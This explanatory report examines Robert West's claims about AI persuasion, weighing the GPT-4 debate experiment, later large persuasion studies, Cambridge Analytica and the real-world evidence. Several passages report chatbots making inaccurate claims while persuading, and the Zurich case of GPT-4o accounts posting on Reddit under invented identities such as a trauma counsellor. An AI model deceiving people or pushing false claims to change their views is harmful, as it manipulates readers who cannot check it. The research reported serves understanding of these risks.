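# Robert West on AI persuasion, microtargeting and online manipulation

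## Who Robert West is and where the public comments come from

Robert West is an associate professor of computer science at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where he heads the Data Science & AI Lab. He became more widely known in April 2024 through an experiment in which people debated either another person or OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Since then he has warned publicly that such models make persuasion cheap, personal and hard to detect, and that people will use them to try to sway elections.

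According to his EPFL staff page, *Robert West*, West works at the intersection of artificial intelligence, natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language) and computational social science (studying how people behave by analysing large bodies of digital data). Before persuasion came up, Swiss broadcasters had him on to discuss an algorithm for making Wikipedia multilingual (2017) and Quotebank (2023), a large collection of news quotations matched to their speakers. An experiment on whether a machine's words persuade people needs both natural language processing, to get the model to argue, and computational social science, to measure the effect on the person it argues with.

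West is a computer scientist and does not study election campaigns. He received his doctorate in computer science from Stanford in 2016 and spent a sabbatical in 2024/2025 at Microsoft Research working on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. So his authority is greatest on what the models can do. Political scientists have long argued over how voters respond to campaigns, and their answers bear heavily on his warnings.

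### The terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write and converse. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right fragment more likely. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers teaches it to follow instructions, including a user's request to defend a position.

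Personalisation means adapting an argument to known facts about the person addressed, such as age or political affiliation. This takes very little work with an LLM. The user adds a few lines about that person to the instructions and asks the model to use them, with no retraining needed.

Microtargeting, which is older than LLMs, means using data about small groups or individuals to send them different messages. A campaign has to know something about each voter and write all the messages. Data brokers and social networks made much of this information available years ago, but microtargeting stayed fairly coarse because a team of copywriters can write dozens of versions of an advert, not a million. A language model can write a million versions and also reply when a voter objects.

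The distinction between persuasion and manipulation is less settled. Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deception or by bypassing a person's judgement. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, says a persuader offers reasons that the listener can inspect and reject, while a manipulator skips that step by deceiving. Linch (2026), however, in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts deception as one form of persuasion, along with hijacking attention and building relationships to get people to do things.

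Simon's distinction is more useful here, though LLMs make it hard to apply. Researchers at King's College London expect AI to influence people mainly through the volume of factual-sounding claims it makes, not all of which need to be accurate. A reader could in principle check them all, but hardly anyone would check forty claims in a ten-minute chat, and an argument can look like an appeal to reason while resting on false claims. Experiments usually measure how much people's agreement with a statement changes after a conversation with a person or an AI, which doesn't show whether a good argument or an invented statistic changed their minds.

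West's warnings cover both persuasion and manipulation. The experiment measured shifts in agreement, so its results concern persuasion. He also warns publicly that chatbots could push false narratives on people who may not know they are talking to a machine, which is manipulation.

### Cambridge Analytica

West's best-known remark compares LLMs to Cambridge Analytica, a political campaigning firm that operated from 2013 to 2018. *Understanding Mass Influence* (Webb, Dowling and Farina, 2021), a case study for Australia's Department of Defence, traces the firm's founding to the ideas of Steve Bannon, a right-wing media executive, and the money of the donor Robert Mercer. Its main purpose was to move American voters towards the Republican Party, and its backers never meant it to make a profit. Its parent company, SCL Group, had run influence operations around the world since the early 1990s.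 Between them, the two firms worked in Nigeria, Kenya, Trinidad and Tobago, Malaysia, the Philippines and the United States, and possibly in the United Kingdom.

The firm licensed commercial records on American voters from brokers such as Acxiom and Experian. It also obtained data from Facebook, and this caused the scandal. An academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had built a personality quiz that ran as a Facebook app, and a few hundred thousand people took it. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data on their users' friends as well, so the app collected data on far more people than had consented. Facebook later put the total at up to 87 million.

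In outline, the quiz scored each person on five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A statistical model then learned which Facebook "likes" tended to go with which scores, so it could estimate the traits of people who had never seen the quiz from their likes. The firm could match those estimates to voter records and choose adverts to suit, on the theory that an anxious voter and an outgoing one respond to different appeals.

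Cambridge Analytica told clients that its methods worked, but it had services to sell. Webb and colleagues wanted to know what had made the operation effective, but they found little reliable public information about it, and much of what they had came from former staff. The most direct evidence came from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, which seized the company's equipment and reported to Parliament in October 2020. It found mostly familiar methods and commonly available technology. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. In internal messages, staff expressed doubts about their own product. The regulator also found no significant involvement by the company in the Brexit referendum.

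That investigation concerned data protection, and nobody has measured how many votes the firm changed, if any. Research on political advertising in general suggests a rough upper limit. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two later experiments with LLMs, a realistic estimate is that such advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. That can decide a very close race, but it is far from the popular story that a secret psychological weapon delivered the 2016 election.

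West called a language model supplied with Facebook likes "Cambridge Analytica on steroids". He was comparing techniques, and pointed out that the firm had used none of the current technology. He was not predicting stolen elections, though people who believe the popular story may hear it that way. There is no proof that Cambridge Analytica's methods worked, so the comparison is not evidence that a language model's would. The firm's weak record also doesn't count for much against West, though readers of the regulator's findings may reason that a much stronger version of something that barely worked might still not do much. One of the firm's weak points was guessing a stranger's personality from likes and choosing an advert based on the guess, and a chatbot can skip the guess and respond to what the person has just said.

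### The dated record

West's public comments on persuasion are few. Several appear only as titles on Avis d'expert·e·s, a website that collects academics' appearances on RTS and RSI, the Swiss public broadcasters in French and Italian. In order:

- **April 2024.** EPFL's news release on the experiment, EPFL's *AI’s new power of persuasion*, with several long quotations from West.
- **15 April 2024.** A broadcast item under the title "The persuasive power of artificial intelligence", on West's page at the broadcasters' site, Avis d’expert‧e‧s' *Robert West*.
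- **16 April 2024.** A second item on the same site, "Debating with an AI can change your mind".
- **Probably 2025.** A joint interview with Ágnes Horvát, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, published as EPFL's *Within five years we may have AI that does science*.
- **4 November 2025.** A broadcast item, "Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence", also on Avis d’expert‧e‧s.
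- **5 February 2026.** An episode of the Inside AI podcast lasting almost an hour and a half, EPFL AI Center's *Conversation with Robert West, EPFL* (2026).

EPFL did not date the Horvát interview, but two remarks suggest it took place in 2025. Horvát describes a study of abstracts from 2024 as work of "the past year" and, when asked about the end of the decade, treats five years as a reasonable time frame. Both remarks fit 2025 much better than 2024 or 2026.

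Except for the broadcasts, everything on the list comes from West's employer. Tanya Petersen, a member of EPFL's communications staff, wrote up the release and the interview. The podcast's host, Marcel Salathé, is co-director of the EPFL AI Center, according to the center's *Inside AI Podcast*. There is nothing improper in that, and it means West's words were published with little editing by outsiders. It also means that nobody in these texts presses him very hard, and the interviewer usually moves on after he makes a strong claim.

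### Who said what

The press covered the experiment twice. New Scientist and others reported on the preprint in spring 2024 (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), and more coverage followed in May 2025, when Nature Human Behaviour published the finished article, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). West is the last of four authors on both. Francesco Salvi, the first author, was also the contact for the 2025 article. Manoel Horta Ribeiro completed a doctorate under West in 2024 and had moved to Princeton by the time the article came out. Riccardo Gallotti works at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento.

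Much of the second wave of coverage quotes Salvi, and readers who know West's warnings could easily mistake Salvi's remarks for his. The line about "armies of bots" microtargeting undecided voters is Salvi's, from The Guardian. Salvi also said in Nature's news report that he expected people to start using LLMs for persuasion as soon as they saw that it worked, which he found "both fascinating and terrifying". Slashdot excerpted that remark in *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates*, and eWeek used the phrase in the headline of *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* but credited it to "researchers".

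The Swiss site save.ch went further. Its article *AI is much more convincing than humans* says all four authors, West included, have little doubt that AI will soon be the biggest opinion maker the world has ever seen. The site cites EPFL as its source, but EPFL's release contains no such forecast. The technology magazine New Atlas did publish something similar in its own voice, about AI becoming "an unprecedented persuasion machine", so save.ch may have attributed a journalist's speculation to the four scientists.

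TechCrunch's *This Week in AI* contains a smaller slip that is harder to spot. It reported that West "warned" readers not to underestimate the persuasive power of LLMs, but that warning is TechCrunch's paraphrase. The quotation that follows it is genuine, comes from EPFL's release, and concerns the then-upcoming American election.

Even the institutes involved have gotten details wrong. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) now more persuasive than humans in debates?* (2025), from Gallotti's institute, FBK, presented the results as a finding about models "such as ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude", although the experiment used only GPT-4. Elsewhere FBK described the AI as more persuasive "to the audience", but the debates had no audience, and the researchers measured the opponent's opinion.

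In EPFL's release, West says that the danger lies in chatbots that create "tailor-made, convincing arguments to push false or misleading narratives online". The same words appear in the abstract of the 2024 preprint, which four people signed, and were evidently copied from one text to the other. In the preprint they describe a concern that others had raised, as background for why the study is worth doing. Both attributions are correct, but only the release supports a statement about what West thinks.

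Words can be attributed to West if an outlet that spoke to him prints them as a quotation under his name, as the EPFL release and the Horvát interview both do. The findings and cautions in the paper belong to all four authors. What Salvi or Gallotti told a reporter is theirs alone, even if West would probably agree with it. Paraphrases, including those by EPFL's own writer, are a fair guide to what West argued but a poor guide to how strongly he put it. For example, EPFL's writer explains that AI models out-argue people because they are "almost every human on the internet put together". West may well have used that phrase, but it isn't in quotation marks in the release.

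## April 2024: the debate experiment and the warning about personalised messages

West based his April 2024 warnings on a single experiment, in which Americans spent ten minutes arguing online with either a stranger or GPT-4. People who faced GPT-4 when it had been given a little personal information about them had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who faced another human. The experiment is much stronger evidence that GPT-4 could argue at least as well as an ordinary person than that the personal information helped, although West emphasised the personal information. A far larger study has since found that personalisation adds little.

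### How the debates worked

Salvi and colleagues recruited American adults on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Each person did one debate, which took about 16 minutes including the surveys and paid about $3.15. The researchers first asked participants for their gender, age, ethnicity, education level, employment status and political affiliation.

Every five minutes, the software randomly assigned an opponent to everyone who had finished this survey. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and either saw the six answers or didn't, which made four groups. When GPT-4 had the answers, the researchers instructed it to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing.

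The software also picked the topic and told each person which side to defend, whatever they thought. The 30 topics were split into three sets of ten by how strongly Americans tend to feel about them. The study's preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), lists whether to keep the penny in the set with the weakest feelings and race in college admissions in the set with the strongest.

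Each session then went through four stages:

1. One minute to rate agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, before knowing which side to argue.
2. Four minutes to write an opening argument.
3. Three minutes to answer the opponent's argument.
4. Three minutes to conclude.

Afterwards people rated their agreement again, and the researchers measured how far the rating had moved towards the opponent's side. For people who had argued in favour of the proposition, they flipped the scale, so that a rating of A became 6 − A. If someone argued for school uniforms and their agreement dropped from 4 to 3, their flipped rating rose from 2 to 3, one point towards the opponent.

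The preprint covered 820 people and reported 81.7% higher odds. The 2025 article covered 900 people and reported 81.2% higher odds, with a 95% interval from 26.0% to 160.7%. The only difference is that the article included 40 more debates, which added 80 people. When the preprint came out, the researchers had finished all 150 debates in three of the four groups, but only 110 in the group where a human opponent saw the personal data.

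The article also has 12 conditions where the preprint has four, because it includes the three sets of topics in the design (2 × 2 × 3, with 50 debates in each). The headline number compares 150 people whose GPT-4 opponent had their personal data with 300 people whose human opponent did not. Neither change added anyone to these two groups.

### What 81% higher odds means

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In this experiment, they are the odds of finishing the debate above a given point on the five-point scale, among people who started from the same rating. If 40% of those who debate a human finish above the midpoint, their odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 1.21, which is a probability of 55%. So in this example an 81% increase in the odds raises the probability by 15 percentage points. Starting from 20%,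 the same multiplier gives only 31%.

Salvi and colleagues also express the odds of 1.812 to 1 as a probability of 64.4% (1.812/2.812). Intuitively, if each person who debated GPT-4 with personal data were paired with a similar person who debated a human, GPT-4 would be the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of the pairs, excluding ties. The figure would be 50% if humans and GPT-4 were equally persuasive. The 95% interval converts to 56% to 72%.

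The 64% figure is how often GPT-4 did better than a human opponent, leaving out ties, not the share of people who changed their minds. Ties are common when people can only choose between five answers. GPT-4 can also do better without persuading anyone. If one person's view hardened by two points against a human opponent and another's hardened by one point against GPT-4, that pair counts as a win for GPT-4.

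In the preprint, people who debated another human hardened their views, moving 0.22 points away from their opponent on average, while those who debated GPT-4 with personal data moved 0.14 points towards it. More than half of the 0.36-point gap therefore comes from people moving away from human opponents. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people partly talk themselves into their assigned side, because they write their own argument before they read the other one. With a standard deviation of 1.18 and 150 people, the 0.14-point shift has a margin of error of roughly 0.19 points either way, so it isn't clear that GPT-4 moved the average person towards its side at all.

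### What the personal information added

The article compares each of the other three groups with people who debated an ordinary human opponent:

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the first row is clearly different from zero. GPT-4 without personal data did about as well as a human, and humans got no measurable benefit from the data.

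GPT-4 beat humans when it had personal data and didn't clearly beat them without it, but this doesn't show that the data made the difference, because the intervals in the first two rows overlap a great deal. Measuring what the data added requires comparing the two GPT-4 groups with each other. The article originally reported P = 0.04 for this comparison, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. This was just under the usual threshold of 5%, and the article said that GPT-4 with personal data "strongly" outperformed GPT-4 without it.

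That P value was miscalculated. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected it to P = 0.07 in *Author Correction*, published on 3 September 2026. The odds were 48.7% higher with personal data than without, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all. The four researchers, including West, now advise caution in crediting personalisation rather than GPT-4's general ability to persuade. They attribute the unclear result to the small groups.

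GPT-4's writing style looked much the same with and without the personal data, so the researchers guessed that it had become more persuasive by using the data to choose which issues to raise. The correction means that the personal data may not have made it more persuasive at all.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, a paper from October 2026, still cites the experiment as showing that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. That figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without such data, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4.

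Salvi and colleagues state four limits of their own:

- People often had to defend a side they didn't believe in, which may have weakened the human arguments. GPT-4 with personal data still came out ahead of humans who happened to agree with their side, though that sample was small.
- The debates were anonymous and followed fixed stages, unlike most arguments online.
- The time limits may have held humans back, especially those who also had to read a profile.
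- Prolific users are not typical Americans, and these ones knew they were in an experiment.

For these reasons they call the study a proof of concept, not a realistic test of how persuasive the models are in the real world. On the topics people felt most strongly about, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data was not statistically significant either. The computer scientist David Losada said in Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025) that facts such as someone's ethnicity or political affiliation may be hard to get outside a study.

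### What West made of it

West told EPFL that the team was "very surprised by the 82% number", rounding the preprint's 81.7%. Immediately afterwards, he made the "Cambridge Analytica on steroids" remark about connecting people's Facebook likes to an LLM.

The experiment used no Facebook data. West connected the two by calling the six facts "only a proxy" for what a model could learn about someone from social media. By that reasoning, if six facts help this much, thousands of likes should help more. That was a reasonable guess in 2024, and the article includes a similar one about personality traits and moral values. But it assumes that GPT-4 gained a lot from the six facts, which the corrected analysis doesn't establish.

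EPFL's writer paraphrased West as saying that the models persuade because they have learned which ways of making an argument tend to work, from many millions of Reddit, Twitter and Facebook threads and from psychology books and papers. West was more tentative in his own words, saying that the models "may be doing things that we don't even know about yet". He suggested asking a model why it says a precise thing to a particular person. Salvi gave a related explanation in PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, saying that most people don't know how to tailor an argument on the fly, while the AI seemed to do it almost effortlessly.

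The experiment showed, more narrowly, that GPT-4 with six facts did better than paid strangers in short written debates. The researchers gave GPT-4 either those six facts or none, so they didn't test whether richer data would help more. They also didn't test where its skill came from. West was inferring on both points, and later studies provide evidence on them.

### Larger tests of personalisation

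The most important of these, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Science in December 2025. The researchers had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

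They tried three kinds of personalisation. The simplest gave the model the person's starting rating and a written explanation of why they held that view. The second trained models on earlier conversations together with these answers and nine demographic and political facts. In the third, a separate model trained on the same information picked the most promising of several possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point. Other changes did much more:

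| Change | Added persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, all methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| A chat with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The two studies don't contradict each other, because the corrected interval from the debate experiment includes effects close to zero. The debate experiment had 150 people in each GPT-4 group, too few to detect an effect as small as 0.43 points, so the larger study should count for far more in judging what personal data adds.

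The best defence of West's claim is that the data still wasn't rich enough. The models in the Science study knew more than GPT-4 did in 2024, including people's own reasons for their views, which is about the most useful information a persuader could have. But they did not have the personality profiles or years of social media activity that West was talking about. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting and cites an argument that personalisation needs psychological information, such as personality traits, to work. West's claim about Facebook likes therefore remains untested.

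More detailed data about people also creates more chances to misjudge them. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals in two studies, and personalised messages raised more than generic ones in only one of them. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. A system that guesses people's traits from their likes will regularly make such mistakes, as Cambridge Analytica's models probably did.

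The Science study tested personalisation in live chats and the gain was still tiny, which counts against the reply that personalisation needs a conversation to work. Conversation itself does help, since chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%. A likely reason for the tiny gain is that a chat makes the profile less necessary. Someone who objects that school uniforms cost too much has told the model which point to address. Every model in the study could respond to such objections, so the 0.43 points measure only what information collected in advance adds. If "tailor-made" arguments include this sort of adjustment, West may well be right about them, but the danger then doesn't depend on data such as Facebook likes.

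### Whether AI beats people at all

West's broader claim that LLMs are more persuasive than humans seemed doubtful for a while. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between LLMs and humans of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

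This average is almost no evidence about personalisation, since the debate experiment was the only one of the seven studies to use it. It also combines very different studies. In some, people read a single message by GPT-3, a much older model, and in others they talked with a newer one. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for model, topic and format together, the results favoured the AI by about half a standard deviation more in live conversations than in single messages. But that analysis fits five factors to only 12 results, and they warn that it may be picking up noise.

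Their search for studies ended in May 2025, and newer models have done better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. It also beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to research them. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

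### Why the models persuade

These experiments also suggest a different explanation from the one in EPFL's release. In the Science study, telling a model to argue from the listener's moral values worked worse than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. So did deep canvassing, a technique campaigners use in long doorstep conversations. Piling up facts worked best. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it to human writing speed and cut its messages to about 50 words, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

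So West is partly right. Training on a wide range of text gives a model a huge amount of material, which it can use very quickly. There is much less evidence that it has learned which argument suits which person.

The evidence better supports his worry about false narratives. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. People barely noticed such errors in the 2026 experiments, where the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

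The number of claims can't explain the 2024 result, though, because the researchers had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage, and it wrote less than its human opponents. Without personal data, it did about as well as they did, much like the slowed-down AI two years later. The result with personal data is still unexplained. Perhaps knowing who you are talking to matters more when you only have room for one or two points, or perhaps that result was partly luck. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with many more people.

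## 2024 to 2026: elections, social media and propaganda that costs nothing

In April 2024, West told EPFL that "one thing we know for sure" about the coming American election was that people would use LLMs to try to swing it. People did use AI in the campaigns of 2024, but researchers who looked for elections it had swung found none. West has since called AI a propaganda machine that costs nothing. Newer experiments largely support him on how well the models argue, but less on the cost, because somebody still has to get voters to listen.

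### What happened in 2024

West's prediction was very safe because he didn't say how many people would try, who they would be or what would count as an attempt. A volunteer who asks ChatGPT to improve a leaflet is using an LLM to try to win votes, and that surely happened many times in 2024. West's reason for worrying was that American elections are where such technology is "always first battle tested".

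Success is harder to judge. EPFL's *Can AI influence election outcomes?* describes a study by the Initiative for Media Innovation, a group based at West's university. The researchers worked with local experts to review election campaigns and results from around the world in 2024. They concluded that AI had only a marginal impact and hadn't swung the elections either way. They also found that manipulated content, which algorithms helped spread, had divided political opinion further.

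This is expert judgement rather than a measurement. Nobody randomly assigned some voters to see AI content and kept it from others, so a shift of half a point could easily have gone unnoticed. The study also covers AI in campaigns generally, whereas West worried about a model that tailors its argument to one person. The study is decent evidence that AI didn't decide the 2024 elections, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if someone used a chatbot to argue with millions of voters individually.

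### The propaganda machine

West made his stronger claim in the EPFL interview he gave with Ágnes Horvát, probably in 2025, when asked whether AI was making misinformation on social media worse. Horvát said that AI produces content faster, so more bots means more misinformation. West pointed to persuasion, saying that a model told to take a stance and defend it does so at a level that is "essentially superhuman". This gives you "a perfect propaganda machine that's free", he said, where people used to pay spin doctors a lot of money.

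"Superhuman" and "free" are separate claims, and neither had much support at the time. The debate experiment had tested GPT-4 only against paid strangers, and the meta-analysis had found no average difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and people.

West's later appearances add little. The title of the November 2025 broadcast doesn't mention persuasion. The EPFL AI Center's notes for the February 2026 podcast list the "surprising persuasive abilities" of LLMs as a topic, along with bias towards English and AI as "a self-improving actor". The wording is the center's, and it doesn't show whether West repeated, softened or extended his earlier claims.

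### Is AI superhuman at persuasion?

The best test so far is the 2026 study in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat elite debaters. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the researchers worked unusually hard to find strong human opponents. They ran a three-week tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. Another 19 opponents were professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had already held about 10,000 such conversations.

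| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Chose the topics, 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This improved their results by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. When persuasiveness was estimated separately for each person, the best human moved opinions by 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

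So "essentially superhuman" was a fair description of AI persuasion in short text conversations between strangers, although West said it before anyone had shown it. But the format suited the AI, because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. The study also didn't include speech, face-to-face meetings, or persuaders the listener already knew and trusted.

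Linch, writing for the research group Forethought, reserves "genuinely superhuman" for systems that clearly beat the most gifted people at several kinds of influence. By that standard, he puts current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. Much of his disagreement with West is over what "superhuman" covers. West was talking more narrowly about defending a stance on request, which is close to what the experiments measured.

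The AI's lead over the debaters depended on how much it wrote and how fast. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. In the earlier comparison, the lead disappeared when the AI had to write at human length and speed. Across the groups in the study, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to have helped as well, which is worrying if the person using the model doesn't care what is true.

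This explanation may not hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave several models the same instruction to rely on information. The instruction made little difference on average, but made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 noticeably less persuasive.

The AI's reliance on speed is also a problem for anyone running fake people on social media, because a stranger who answers every post within a second with 300 words doesn't look human. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but it lost its lead. A bot that has to pass for human would therefore probably have to give up much of its advantage over humans. It might still argue about as well as a coached champion debater, which is more than enough for most propaganda.

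### What the voter experiments found

Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) ran the experiments closest to West's worry about elections, measuring candidate preferences rather than policy opinions. Around the 2024 American election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. According to Simon, these conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video adverts do, and the AI persuaded people mainly with relevant facts and evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the effects at several times those of typical political adverts. Advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, but an effect several times larger could decide a close election if enough voters had such a conversation.

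The chatbots' facts weren't always right. *AI chatbots can persuade voters to change their minds* (2025), a commentary in Nature, reports that chatbots supporting right-wing positions were especially prone to inaccurate claims. A campaign could therefore spread the false narratives West worries about without meaning to deceive anyone, just by asking a chatbot to argue for its candidate.

Lin and colleagues took their figures for adverts from earlier studies with other participants, which Chen and colleagues consider a weak comparison. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared adverts and chatbots directly on the question of whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. A campaign video of up to a minute raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and a chat with one of four AI models raised it by 20.3. The chatbots also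 did better on the second topic, the minimum wage, but a technical fault had blanked out the video, so the researchers had to use a figure from an earlier study.

The chat's lead of about 50% over a campaign advert is impressive, but the chat requires much more of people. The video takes less than a minute to watch and no effort. The typical chat took seven turns and required the participant to type 68 words, which survey participants do because they are paid.

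It is also unclear how much of the change would last until election day. Before 2026, researchers had followed people for at most two months after a persuasive conversation with an AI. The small effect that Hackenburg and colleagues could still detect after a longer gap suggests that people had changed their minds and weren't just pleasing the researchers. But a campaign that talked to voters in the spring could expect little of the change to last until November. It would have to talk to them shortly before the vote or repeatedly, and nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

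### What "free" leaves out

The 2026 study gives enough detail to estimate roughly what a conversation costs. A typical one lasted 14 minutes, and the AI wrote six replies totalling nearly 1,800 words. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of a word, so the replies come to about 2,400 tokens. The model also processes its instructions and the conversation so far before each reply, so 20,000 tokens in total is a generous estimate. Prices vary a lot between models, but at an assumed £15 per million tokens, the conversation would cost 30p.

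The canvassers in the study earned £140 an hour, so 14 minutes of their time cost about £33, over a hundred times as much as the AI's side of a conversation. That rate was meant to attract good people and is probably far above normal pay. Even the ordinary participants who acted as persuaders, at £12 an hour, cost £2.80 per conversation. The AI would still be cheaper than they were if the true token price were five times the assumed one, so West was right that arguing now costs next to nothing.

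The researchers also had to pay the people listening about £12 an hour, which came to £2.80 each, roughly nine times the price of everything the AI wrote. Campaigns don't usually pay voters to listen, but they do pay for adverts, phone numbers and staff to find people who will.

Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that a team led by Zhongren Chen estimated the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $75 with an LLM and $100 with traditional campaign methods. Using an LLM therefore saves about a quarter to a half of the cost, but it is far from free. The team also found that traditional methods currently scale better.

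The estimate was based on LLMs being about as persuasive as traditional methods, but newer models are more persuasive. If a chatbot is now 1.5 times as persuasive as an advert, as in the immigration experiment, and everything else stays the same, the cost falls to between $32 and $50. Further gains in persuasiveness would lower it further. Cheaper tokens would make little difference, because generating the text is already a small part of the cost.

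West's own comparison was with spin doctors, and that narrow comparison holds up well. A spin doctor works out what to say, but campaigns have always had to pay separately for airtime. AI makes working out what to say almost free for everyone, including small charities and local activists who could never afford a spin doctor. So far it doesn't provide the airtime as well, although the phrase "propaganda machine" suggests that it does.

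### The missing evidence from the real world

Three writers made versions of this objection in autumn 2026. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, which he considers contrived. For example, the canvassers in the donation experiment were competing for shares of a £1 bonus, and people may behave differently with larger sums of their own money.

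Tadepalli goes furthest, arguing that if these models were superhuman persuaders in practice, we should be able to see the results, since every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use them. He finds no evidence of such results and concludes that the models' success in studies doesn't carry over to the real world.

Hackenburg and colleagues concede much of this. They point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. If a chatbot moves people three times as much as a social media post but only one person in a hundred agrees to chat, the post has over thirty times the total effect. They also accept that 14-minute conversations are hard to reproduce when nobody pays the participants.

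But Tadepalli's conclusion is too strong. His argument holds only if any effects of AI persuasion would be visible, and many wouldn't be. A voter who changes sides after talking to a bot looks like any other voter who changes sides. A shift of one or two points among part of the electorate would be lost in the ordinary error of opinion polls. People who run covert operations try not to be noticed, so the public record consists mostly of those who got caught. West made a related point to EPFL, saying that detection tools undercount AI text.

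In a well-known case outside the laboratory, researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Linch, the accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of real users. In OpenAI's own test, where contractors rated arguments written for the same kind of discussion, GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile. The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

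This is very close to what West had warned about, since the readers didn't know they were dealing with a machine and some of what persuaded them was invented. They also weren't paid for their attention. But persuasion was easier on that forum because people go there to have their minds changed. A bot that commented uninvited on someone's holiday photos would be much less persuasive.

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists recent reports of extremist groups using AI to scale up recruitment and of influence operations using it to produce content quickly in many languages. AISI adds that these examples don't show how well any of it works. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert operations now also use AI for two-way text conversations with voters and other members of the public. One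 of their sources is a case study by the company Convos of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in which its own AI was involved. Such companies have the same reason to exaggerate as Cambridge Analytica did.

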